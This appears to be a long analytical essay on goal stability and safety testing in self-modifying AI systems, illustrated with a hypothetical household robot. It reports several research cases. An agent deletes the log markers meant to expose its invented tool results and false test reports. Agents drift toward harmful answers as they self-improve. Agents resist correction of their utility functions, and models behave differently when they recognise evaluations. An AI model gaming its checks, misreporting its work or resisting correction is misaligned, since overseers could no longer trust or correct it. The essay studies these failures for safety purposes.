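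A reader objected that the theory measures how much a goal has changed but not whether it should change. If the household robot's exit rule leaves out the cellar hatch and the family corrects it, the robot could treat the correction as damage and restore the old rule. To prevent that, the family would have to find and change every memory and habit that could bring the mistake back, whereas in a simpler machine they could have edited one sentence.

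## Can goals stay fixed while everything else changes?

Goertzel relies on goals that grow back, while the designers of AERA and experience-based AI use the blunter method of putting the motivational subsystem where the system cannot rewrite it. Goertzel thinks no such barrier will hold in a system as intelligent as a person. Both sides want the system's methods to keep changing, and they disagree only about whether any part of the system can be protected from rewriting.

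### Goertzel's objections to locks

In his 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel lists four common proposals for keeping a system's goals fixed: make part of the system unchangeable, build guardrails into its motivation, appoint one AI as another's guardian, or have several AIs watch each other. He has a "strong feeling" that none of them will work for systems at or beyond the human level, and gives four reasons.

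He expects the adaptable parts of a system to find ways around the fixed parts. A household robot that cannot edit its exit rule can still change what it counts as an exit or where it points its camera. Steunebrink and colleagues partly agree, conceding that even careful programming could not stop their system from altering its own hardware to bypass a drive. So neither side thinks locking a rule is enough. Locking it still helps, because a robot that has to open its own casing to escape the rule needs tools and time, and the family may notice. Without the lock, a programming slip could remove the rule in an instant. Goertzel's metagoals are open to the same objection, since he admits that later self-modifications might get around them.

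He also argues that human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so a precise copy of any one set is unlikely to be coherent. This is a good argument against locking in a complete statement of human values, but a weak one against locking in a rule about exits. It also largely does not apply to experience-based AI, which locks only the routines that act on the drives and lets people revise the drives themselves.

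His third reason is that no software lock prevents a system that deals with people from asking, bribing or persuading them to change its "unchangeable" parts. The robot might truthfully tell a teenager that the hall would be tidier without the exit rule.

Goertzel points out that guardians need good motives themselves, as human affairs show. This applies to AERA, where a second AERA system can supervise the first, because the supervisor also learns. A guardian too simple to have motives avoids the problem. One example is a pressure mat that sounds an alarm when something heavy stays in a doorway, although it protects only the doorways where someone has put one.

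Goertzel gives each reason in a sentence and refers readers to his earlier writings for the details. He calls his own alternative "a bit fuzzy and slippery". His objections concern systems at or above human level, so a lock on a system's goals might hold early in its development and fail later.

### A shrinking list of exits

A lock preserves the wording of a rule, but the rule's effect depends on concepts that the system learns. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains why this is hard to avoid. To prevent agents from deluding themselves about how well they were doing, he proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. Because the model doesn't exist yet when the designers write the goal, they have to write a specification that the agent later matches to structures in the model it learns. "Exit" is a specification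 of this kind, so what it matches can change whenever the model does.

Suppose the designers define an exit as any opening that people use to leave the house. The robot keeps an opening on its list if someone has used it in the last 200 departures. At first, people leave 150 times by the front door, 48 times by the back door and twice by the cellar hatch. The robot then puts a box beside the hatch, which doesn't cover it but makes it awkward to reach. Nobody uses the hatch during the next 200 departures, so the robot takes it off the list and stacks boxes on top. Next it lines up chairs beside the back door, and eventually people stop using that door too. By its own records, the robot has never blocked an exit, but the number of exits has fallen from three to one.

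Each revision followed the evidence, but the robot had produced that evidence itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this effect performativity, meaning that a learning system changes the world it learns from. A recommendation system, for example, changes what its users do. The effect grows with the system's influence, so a robot that arranges all the furniture is at more risk than one that only vacuums.

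The designers could fix the meaning as well, by giving the robot the coordinates of the three exits. The list would never shrink, but it would also leave out the door of a new extension. As a compromise, the robot could add exits by itself but need a person's approval to remove one. The robot would sometimes protect an opening that nobody could escape through, but that would do little harm. This works because wrongly keeping an exit on the list is clearly safer than wrongly removing one. For a drive such as helping the resident, it is much harder to say which way the robot should err.

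### Priorities under overload

An overloaded AERA system can deactivate weaker models and lower the priority of some drives. Nivel and colleagues also let it raise the likelihood threshold below which it ignores goals and predictions.

Any of these measures can weaken the exit rule. A goal derived from the exit drive through three models, each with a reliability of 0.9, has a likelihood of 0.73 if the drive has a likelihood of 1. An overloaded robot that raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 will ignore this goal but still pursue one derived through two models, which has a likelihood of 0.81. The robot therefore first stops noticing the less obvious ways of blocking an exit.

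Lowering a drive's priority is more direct, and the robot might learn to prefer it. Suppose it has a drive to keep up with its work. At a party, guests move chairs all evening, and every move gives the exit drive more to check. When the robot lowers the exit drive's priority, the overload ends at once. A model that connects the two events would predict correctly every time, and after nine successes its reliability would be 0.9. The robot would thus learn to relax the exit rule when the exits most need attention. The S1 experiments did not test how likely this is.

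Experience-based AI has a milder form of the problem. Its fixed controller ranks goals by value and confidence and ignores low-ranking ones when resources are scarce. People can give a constraint a high value, but the confidence depends on what the system has learned. In either design, the builders could reserve some computing power for a few constraints and forbid the system to lower their priority. The robot would then serve the drinks late, which seems acceptable.

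### Keeping to the letter

A system can also meet the observable test for a drive without achieving what its designers wanted. S1, for example, counted a new question as a sign that it had pleased the interviewer, but an interviewee could also get more questions by answering so badly that the interviewer had to ask again. S1, which learned by watching people who answered properly, did not do this, but a system that searches for its own methods might.

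For the household robot, a blocked exit might mean an object standing in a doorway. Visitors keep leaving their bags at the back door, so the robot adopts the subgoal of locking it. The visitors then leave their bags elsewhere, which satisfies the rule as written but defeats its purpose, because nobody can get out through the locked door.

Maier and colleagues argue that any written objective is only a proxy for what its developers want. Under strong optimisation, doing better on the proxy can eventually mean doing worse by the developers. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The researchers think this is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for a milder outcome are too narrow to expect, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. The risk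 remains even if they are wrong about the default. AERA's scarce resources offer some protection, because the system settles for the best subgoals it has found in the time available, but that protection weakens as the system gets faster.

*Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence* (Thórisson, 2017) compares the drives a designer supplies to the drives for survival and reproduction that evolution gave living things. The comparison also illustrates a problem, because a drive can stay the same and no longer lead to the result it evolved for. For example, people still have the drives connected with reproduction, but many use contraception.

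### Who may change the goals

People could repair all these failures if they could correct the system. AERA makes this difficult, because Nivel and colleagues designed it to weigh outside instruction against what it already knows. If the robot has dropped the cellar hatch from its list of exits, it will evaluate the family's correction against that same faulty list.

Steunebrink and colleagues lock the motivational subsystem partly to protect the goals and partly so that people can revise drives and constraints while the system runs. Without the lock, the robot could accept a new rule and then rewrite the routine that derives subgoals from it, so that the rule had no effect.

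They do not specify who counts as a stakeholder or how the system would recognise one. Making goals easy to update also makes Goertzel's point about persuasion more pressing, because the robot would not need to break anything if it could persuade the teenager to enter the change. The family could let a single adult add a constraint but require two adults to approve removing one.

The lock also does not stop the robot from interfering with the people who can change its rules. It might hide the tablet the family uses to change them, or behave so well on inspection days that nobody thinks of changing them. Whether a planning system would have a reason to do this depends on how it evaluates its own future.

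### When an agent would change its own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this question mathematically, and prepared a shorter version for the same year's AGI conference. Their agent chooses the actions with the highest value, where

value = utility now + γ × value of what follows

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. An action can affect the world and can also replace the agent's utility function or its policy, the complete rule by which it chooses actions. The result depends on whether the agent judges the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have then, and on whether it realises that a modification will change how it acts.

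Suppose the robot earns 1 for each day that the exits stay clear. It expects to succeed on 95 per cent of days, and γ is 0.9. Keeping its utility function is then worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9), or 9.5. It discovers that it could install a new function that awards 1 every day whatever happens. From the next day, it would no longer bother with the exits, and they would be clear only half the time. The three kinds of agent in the paper would value this change differently:

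| Agent | How it evaluates the change | Keep | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have | 9.5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will act as before | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, taking its new behaviour into account | 9.5 | 5.45 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. The ignorant agent does not distinguish between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to make such a change. The paper's main theorem is that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function, however it modifies itself. Hibbard had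 already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions, but his result showed only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications.

The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well by its original utility function. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations, as when the robot tapes a photograph over its camera, and it doesn't cover the shrinking list of exits. Everitt and colleagues define utility directly over the history of actions and observations, so the goal contains no learned concept whose meaning could change.

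AERA probably falls between the realistic and ignorant agents. It simulates the effects of its subgoals and judges them by its present drives, but it can only judge the effects its models predict. If the robot has learned that lowering a drive's priority relieves overload, but not how the lower priority will change its treatment of the exits, it has no reason to leave the priority alone.

This result partly supports Goertzel, because the realistic agent keeps its goals without a lock or any penalty for self-modification. But it does this by predicting what its modified self will do, and a system cannot fully predict a more intelligent successor. The result helps mainstream alignment researchers more, because an agent has the same reason to keep a bad goal as a good one. Everitt and colleagues say that if the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts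 to change it. If its utility function is supposed to improve through learning, it will want to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers utility in the short run. This favours the lock in experience-based AI, which could preserve the system's curiosity.

The model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, so its resistance to designers is an inference. The strength of that resistance would depend on the change. Suppose the family adds the cellar hatch to the exit rule, and the extra work reduces the robot's success with the other exits from 95 to 94 per cent. Judged by its old rule, the robot loses 0.09, or about a tenth of one good day, so it would not go to much trouble to prevent the change. If the family abolished the rule and the exits were then clear only half the time, the robot would lose 4.05. A more patient robot,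 with γ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, would lose eleven times as much in each case.

Designers might reduce the resistance by keeping goals short-term. AERA's goals have deadlines, and the software keeps putting the drives back into memory. If a robot's goal is to keep the hall clear for the next minute, the family can change the rule next week without affecting that goal. A robot with only short-term goals would therefore have little reason to prevent an update, but one preparing the house for a wedding in June might have more.

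### When a fixed goal damages learning

A goal can also stay the same while the system loses its ability to learn what the goal requires. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied this danger in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* by asking when a self-modifying agent can still rely on a standard guarantee from learning theory. (This is Charles Wang of Columbia University, not the designer of NARS.) Under that guarantee, a learner with enough examples will probably come close to the best rule available to it, whatever fixed source the examples come from.

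It holds only if the learner's family of possible rules is limited. The usual measure of this limit is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can classify in every possible way. Suppose the robot considers only rules of the form "an opening is an exit if it is at least so many centimetres wide". By choosing the minimum width, it can classify any single opening either way. But given two openings of different widths, no such rule makes the narrower one an exit and the wider one not, so the VC dimension is 1. If the robot could add an exception for every opening, it could fit any set of examples perfectly and still have no basis for classifying the next opening.

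Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the combined set of all rules the agent could reach has a finite VC dimension. The first version of their paper limited the VC dimension of each successive family of rules separately. The revised version corrects this, because families that each have a finite VC dimension can have an infinite one when combined. The correction matters for AERA and experience-based AI, whose designers stress that each change is small. Any real machine technically meets the condition, because a program that fits in one gigabyte of memory can represent only a finite number of rules. But this limits the VC dimension only to about eight billion, which is far too high for the examples from one household to support the guarantee.

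Wang and colleagues make stronger assumptions to show that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn. They assume that the agent accepts any change it can prove will immediately raise its utility, that it can always find a more flexible family of rules that fits its evidence at least as well, and that its utility function rewards flexibility for its own sake. Few designers would choose such a reward. Without it, an agent that permits ever more flexible rules may still cross the limit, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. A far-sighted agent might also reject a change that would harm its later learning.

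Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two gates. A change must keep the agent within a fixed limit on flexibility, and it must also reduce errors on a separate set of test examples by at least

2ε + τ

where ε allows for chance differences between the test examples and the world, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Suppose the limit on the VC dimension is 10, τ is 2 percentage points and the designers want 95 per cent confidence. If the unspecified constant in the formula for ε is 1, then 1,300 test examples make ε about 10 points, so a change must reduce errors by 22 points. With 130,000 examples, it must reduce them by 4.

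The second gate also limits the number of changes. If the robot starts with 30 per cent errors and the best permitted rule makes 5 per cent, it can accept at most twelve changes, because each must remove at least 2 percentage points. AERA makes thousands of changes, though the two are not strictly comparable because many of AERA's might count as ordinary learning within one family of rules. The gap still shows how much such a guarantee could limit self-modification. The mathematics also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, but a robot can change the examples it later receives through its own actions, such as moving furniture.

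The guarantee holds only while the gates remain intact. Wang and colleagues warn that the agent may have a reason to weaken them, so designers must make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside, or require every change to them to preserve the same limit. The first two options support the builders of AERA and experience-based AI. The third is closer to Goertzel's metagoals, but the rule protecting the gates then needs protection itself, and Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved this. Their result therefore supports locking part of the learning process, as AERA's fixed executive partly does, but not necessarily locking the goals.

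*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to correction. It treats human feedback and written principles as signals that an agent must learn from, and warns that feedback becomes "toothless" if the agent's changes make it resistant to further updates. Suppose the family tells the robot that the cellar hatch is an exit. A robot with a limited set of rules might conclude that other rarely used openings can also be exits. A robot that can make an exception for anything might accept the correction and clear the hatch, but go on stacking boxes under the attic window.

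## Can experience and tests show that a growing system is safe?

A lock can keep a rule's wording from changing, but people have to watch the system to learn whether the rule still works. The builders of AERA and experience-based AI rely on records of how the system behaves. They rate each small change by its results and, under Test Theory, test the whole system under pressure. How much these records can prove depends on simple statistics and on whether the system stays the same long enough for those statistics to apply.

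### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers ask the household robot to prepare the hall for visitors 300 times, and it never blocks an exit. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1 per cent, the result is about 0.05, so a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts would pass all 300 tests only about one time in twenty. If a robot does pass them all, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For any large number of tests without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

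A robot that prepares the hall every day and fails 1 per cent of the time would block an exit about 36 times in ten years. The testers would need about 11,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to one expected failure in ten years. They would also have to vary the conditions as much as real life does, because 300 tests with the same furniture on the same quiet afternoon provide evidence closer to that of one test than of 300 varied ones.

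The calculation also assumes that the robot in the house is the same as the one they tested. Suppose it learned something just before the 291st test that made it less careful. Only the last ten tests apply to the new version, and ten clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent. The testers could freeze the robot after every change and start again, but 300 tests for each of 10,000 changes would be three million tests, which would take almost six years at one a minute. Each version's failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The builders can fairly reply that learning to fold towels is unlikely to affect the exits, so most of the old record still counts. That may be true, but the argument depends on the robot's design, and the test results alone do not support it.

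Rare disasters cause a different problem, because a dangerous fault can go unnoticed until one happens. With a 1 in 300 chance of fire each year, a house has about a 97 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A robot that kept the cellar hatch covered all that time would probably have no deaths on its record. Testers could find the fault much sooner by inspecting the hatch or holding a fire drill, but only if they thought of the hatch.

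More testing doesn't help if the robot behaves differently when tested, which can happen without any plan to deceive. If inspectors always carry a clipboard and praise a clear hall, the robot may learn to clear the hall when it sees a clipboard. Even three million inspections would then measure only how often it fails on inspection days. OpenAI's system card for its language model GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported increased signs that the model recognised evaluations.

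### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The nearest experiments on self-modification use agents built around language models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with results on coding benchmarks. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can rewrite the program, but the model's parameters stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

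1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The resulting child attempts ten coding tasks, and goes on to a larger set if it can still edit code.
4. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

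The agents cannot change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive, just as AERA cannot change its executive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent in a separate run. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

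Part of a gain like this may be luck, because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will seem to make progress even if nothing improves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose a system tries 99 useless changes and accepts any that beats the current score. If the errors in the scores are independent, on average it will accept about four changes and its final score will be 2.5 standard deviations too high. For an agent that solves half of its tasks and attempts 50 for each score, that is about 18 percentage points of false progress.

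Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from their SWE-bench run on Polyglot, which gives better evidence than a high SWE-bench score because Polyglot had played no part in selecting the agent. It solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks, twice as many as the original agent. When they gave it a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent with the same model. Trials can evidently find good changes without proofs, as the builders of experience-based AI argue.

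These benchmarks measured only coding skill. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the system fix a fault. In long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote a made-up command and a made-up report that all tests had passed, without running a tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

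In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers from its log. The check then found nothing because the model no longer had markers to imitate, but the model could still invent results.

Keeping the agent with the highest score would have meant keeping one that cheated. Each agent was tested on only three tasks, but testing it on three thousand would not have helped, because removing the markers defeated the check on every task. Hiding the checking code helped somewhat, since the researchers saw this kind of cheating more often when the agents could read that code. But the check still relied on evidence in code that the agent could edit. The household robot could do something similar by changing how it logs objects in doorways. The researchers could at least see what had happened,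 because the archive kept every change as readable code.

Some other systems leave less of the process fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem. Testers cannot examine the modified agent in advance, because it does not exist until the work has begun.

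### Agents that get better and less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changes while an agent improves at something else. They looked for "misevolution", meaning self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, in changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Nobody attacked it or encouraged it to accept harmful requests. In another, an optimiser spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow for solving coding problems. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful code, and tried adding a short warning to their instructions:

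| Agent and measure | Before | After | After, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first comparison is between an agent with strategies in its prompt and one without them, so the extra text may account for part of the drop. The workflow result is harder to dismiss. The optimiser had settled on making three independent attempts and picking the best. The final step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. As with the chair and the umbrella stand by the front door, parts that seemed safe separately were dangerous together.

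Shao and colleagues also followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, giving it ten test queries after every tenth conversation. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from this it learned that refunds lead to high ratings. No analysis of the first 50 rounds could have predicted this, because the agent had not yet granted the refund. When models trained on data they had generated, safety declined gradually instead. Tests designed to catch only one of these patterns could miss the other.

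The researchers also wrote 40 short histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. One model, acting as a medical assistant, reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. On average, the models made an unsafe choice in 71.8 per cent of cases with the memories and in none without them. A warning to treat the memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4 per cent. Since the researchers designed the histories to make the shortcuts tempting, these figures show that the failure can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

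Their most quoted result on tools is that agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, averaged over eight models. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that did not reuse tools, so we cannot tell how much the reuse added to the risk. Even the best model refused only 7.3 per cent of outside software containing hidden malicious code, though it refused 69 per cent when told to assess safety first. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The experiments still show that testing an agent before it starts to learn is not enough, even if every later change improves its work.

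### Certifying each change

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter way to accept changes. The present version of a system and a modified candidate attempt the same tasks, and a gate weighs the results as if an imaginary gambler were betting on the candidate. The gambler starts with one coin and stakes part of the money on each task. The gate adopts the candidate if the gambler reaches 40 coins. If the candidate is no better than the present version, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent.

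Small risks accumulate over many changes, so the gate also limits their total. If the total is δ, the test of the k-th candidate may use up

δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ at 5 per cent, the first candidate gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. However many follow, the shares never add up to more than 5 per cent. The system therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of never adopting a change that fails to improve its score. This answers the worry about ten thousand small risks.

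The guarantee holds only if the score keeps its meaning, the sampling of test tasks remains valid, and the system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of risk already used. Wu and colleagues call these parts a protected verification layer. The agent that removed its markers shows why the evidence must be protected too. The statistical approach therefore needs locked parts, as AERA does, whereas Goertzel hoped to do without them.

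Wu and colleagues tested the gate on 2,000 simulated runs of a small numerical problem. At one of two accuracy settings, a system that adopted any change that looked good in a quick trial made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The gate made no such mistakes but needed about nine times as many comparisons. The researchers point out that, with zero errors in 2,000 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.19 per cent. A simpler gate that allowed every candidate the same 5 per cent risk of error also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment does not show that the shared limit is worth having.

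Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier. The gate accepted a checkpoint, trained with a lower learning rate, that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It rejected the next candidate, whose small gain disappeared on fresh draws from the confirmation images. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but not that it stays reliable over thousands of decisions. They now describe their earlier, longer training runs as exploratory.

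The method suits large improvements better than the tiny ones favored in AERA and experience-based AI. Suppose a new granule helps the household robot with one task in 10,000 and never does harm. The test used for the image classifier counts only the cases in which the two versions get different results. The first candidate would pass with six wins and no losses, but the robot would need about 60,000 tasks to get them. At 50 tasks a day, that takes more than three years. The thousandth candidate would need 25 wins, or almost 14 years. Simulation could speed this up. Engineers could also test granules in batches, but a batch could then pass with a bad granule in it if a very good one outweighed the harm.

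Even a correct certificate may not rule out the most serious danger. Suppose a change raises the robot's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent but makes it start a fire once in every 100,000 tasks. If a fire counts as only one failed task, the change scores as a clear improvement. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not bound catastrophic losses.

In November 2026, Gao, Qi and Cui, in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates on agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows. They tested the gates on three question-answering and programming benchmarks, with two language models and 30 rounds of changes. When a gate accepted any change that raised the score, 45.59 per cent of the changes it accepted were not improvements. Of two versions of the statistical Gödel machine, one accepted no changes, which is safe but stops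 the system from growing, and the other accepted three changes across all its runs.

Their own gate, TRUST, allows a certain share of the changes it accepts to be bad. In the experiments that share was only 2.78 per cent, and the agents ended with the highest average gain, 24.84 percentage points. But TRUST also rejected at least about four-fifths of the changes that would have helped.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings that Gao and colleagues chose, it allows up to 30 per cent of accepted changes, on average, to lower the true score by 10 points or more. A 9-point drop does not count as a failure, so five such changes could lower the score by 45 points without violating the guarantee. Wu and colleagues note that statisticians who studied updates to medical software had already described this slow decline, which they call bio-creep. The guarantee is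 therefore far too loose for a fire exit. Developers could give the exit rule a separate score with almost no tolerance, but they would then need many thousands of tests without a failure to show that failures are rare enough.

### When a test becomes a lesson

*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes training older versions of the language model Claude to behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's test scores, but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own dilemmas worked better, reducing misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though the test situations were quite different. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

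This gives some support to Wang and to the designers of Test Theory, who want a system to understand its lessons, not just practise the right answers. It also shows how a good test can stop being evidence. If the robot's teachers drill it on clearing the dining room with full cupboards, its next success at that task will be weak evidence of how it will behave in a crowded kitchen. The problem is worse for a robot that never stops learning, because it also learns from every test. Testers could avoid this by examining a copy of the robot and then deleting the copy, along with what it learned.

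Even good alignment training may not generalize far. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since one describes methods that generalized unusually well and the other describes a common result. Neither covers a model that kept learning for years after this training.

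### How little the field measures

Researchers have produced far more self-improving systems than measurements of their safety. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in July and classed only 60 of them, just under 5 per cent, as work on theory, limits or safety. The exact share means little because their search terms shaped the sample. But they also found "essentially no technical literature" on the kind of measurement a regulator would need, which is evidence of what a system is and isn't improving that outsiders could audit.

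Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that a self-improving system can learn from. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by running a program to see whether it works, then learned judges such as other language models, and finally the system's own confidence. In their survey, self-improvement worked best where the signal was strongest. AERA's ratings come from events in the world, so they rank fairly high, but they only assess predictions. A judge would have to decide whether the robot has respected the spirit of the exit rule, which is much harder to check.

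Studies of self-improving systems often leave out basic controls. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60 per cent evaluated the result on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and only 22 per cent repeated the whole process and checked the results of at least two repeats. The true figures may be lower, because an AI assistant did most of the classification, and in a random sample classified by a person the shares were 45 and 14 per cent.

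Twenty-six of the studies claimed that the system had become better at improving itself. Only four tested this by giving an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure the same starting system and the same budget. Without that comparison, scores may be rising faster only because the system has reached a stage where progress is easy. The distinction matters to people trying to predict the system's growth, because they need to know whether it will speed up.

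Separate test tasks are not enough if the same kind of judge scores both the practice tasks and the test tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that the final result then reflects the judge's bias. They cite a system whose own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the number of correct answers stayed the same. They also cite a robot whose new skills kept passing their tests, although the robot never completed the task the skills were for.

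Chen, Wang and Qu describe a more hopeful case, A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training of a language model for several weeks without human help. Partway through, its internal scores reached record highs while its results on an outside measure stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to count a suspiciously high internal score against a candidate. It could do this only because it had the outside measure. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, says in Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026) that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

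### Would readable parts make the difference?

AERA's builders could object that nearly all this evidence comes from language models, whose knowledge is spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read directly. The objection is partly right. A language model learns in training to refuse some requests, and a long prompt can weaken that tendency. AERA has no such trained tendencies, and its software keeps restoring its drives.

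However, the statistics of clean records and the refund problem apply to both kinds of system. An AERA robot that got praise after covering the cellar hatch could build a model connecting the action to the praise, and the model's rating would rise as long as the praise continued.

AERA has an advantage here, because an engineer could find that model. It would contain a cause, an effect and a record of successes, and the engineer could delete it without retraining anything. The engineer could also search the memory before an accident for every model that puts an object in a doorway. This would help especially with rare disasters, because a search can find a dangerous plan that the robot has never carried out.

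The experiments with language-model agents suggest that readability helps but has limits. Zhang and colleagues could see exactly how their agent had removed its markers because the change was a few lines of code. Shao and colleagues could also read their optimised workflow, but it looked harmless until they tested it. A search for models that mention doorways would miss the cellar hatch if the robot did not class the hatch as an exit.

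The other difficulty is the number of models. At one minute each, reading 10,000 models would take about four weeks of full-time work, and the robot would keep learning in the meantime. Checking every pair for dangerous combinations at the same rate would take about 95 years without a break. Software could do most of the searching, but someone would have to tell it what to look for, or trust another AI to decide.

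Nobody appears to have shown that inspection works on a mature AERA system. The S1 experiments tested whether the system could learn to hold a conversation, not whether a reader of its models could predict what it would do wrong. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort. They could let a system grow to thousands of models, plant a few that are harmful only in combination, and ask inspectors to find them before the system acts on them. They could then repeat the test on a system ten times as large to see whether inspectors can still find the harmful models.

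## Can teaching finish before the system outgrows its teachers?

Finding a harmful model in a growing system helps only if people can still remove it. In his slides for the 2017 safety workshop, Steunebrink argued that they may lose this power, and that teaching therefore has a time limit:

1. To control a powerful entity, a controller must be at least as powerful.
2. Some AI systems could grow much more powerful than people and their tools. After that, only the system itself could control it.
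3. Its ethical values must therefore become stable. Otherwise nobody has any assurance about how it will restrain itself in the long run.
4. This must happen while people can still control the system directly, before it can prevent someone from pressing the off-switch, either physically or by persuasion.

He called this limit the "deadline of control", before which teachers have to "complete" their work. He put "complete" in quotation marks, presumably because a system that keeps learning never finishes its education. He concluded that teachers and the institutions that accredit and monitor them carry more responsibility than programmers.

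The family needs to finish teaching the household robot before it can stop them from switching it off. Until then, they can correct mistakes in its lessons. Afterwards, they can do so only if the robot lets them, so its values need to be right as well as stable.

### How much power a controller needs

The first premise is false as it stands, because weak controllers can succeed when the stronger party cannot get at the controls or has no wish to resist. A small circuit breaker can cut off a current that could burn the house down, and the current cannot plan a way round it. A child can stop a lorry by pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing, and a patient who knows no medicine can refuse an operation. The driver and the surgeon could ignore them, but they accept the rules.

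Steunebrink needs only the weaker premise that people cannot reliably stop a system that has a reason to resist and can foresee and block every means they have of stopping it. This premise is hard to deny, and it still sets a deadline for teaching. It also implies two ways to postpone that deadline. Teaching can remove the system's reason to resist, and barriers, such as a battery that only a person can change, can limit its ability to resist.

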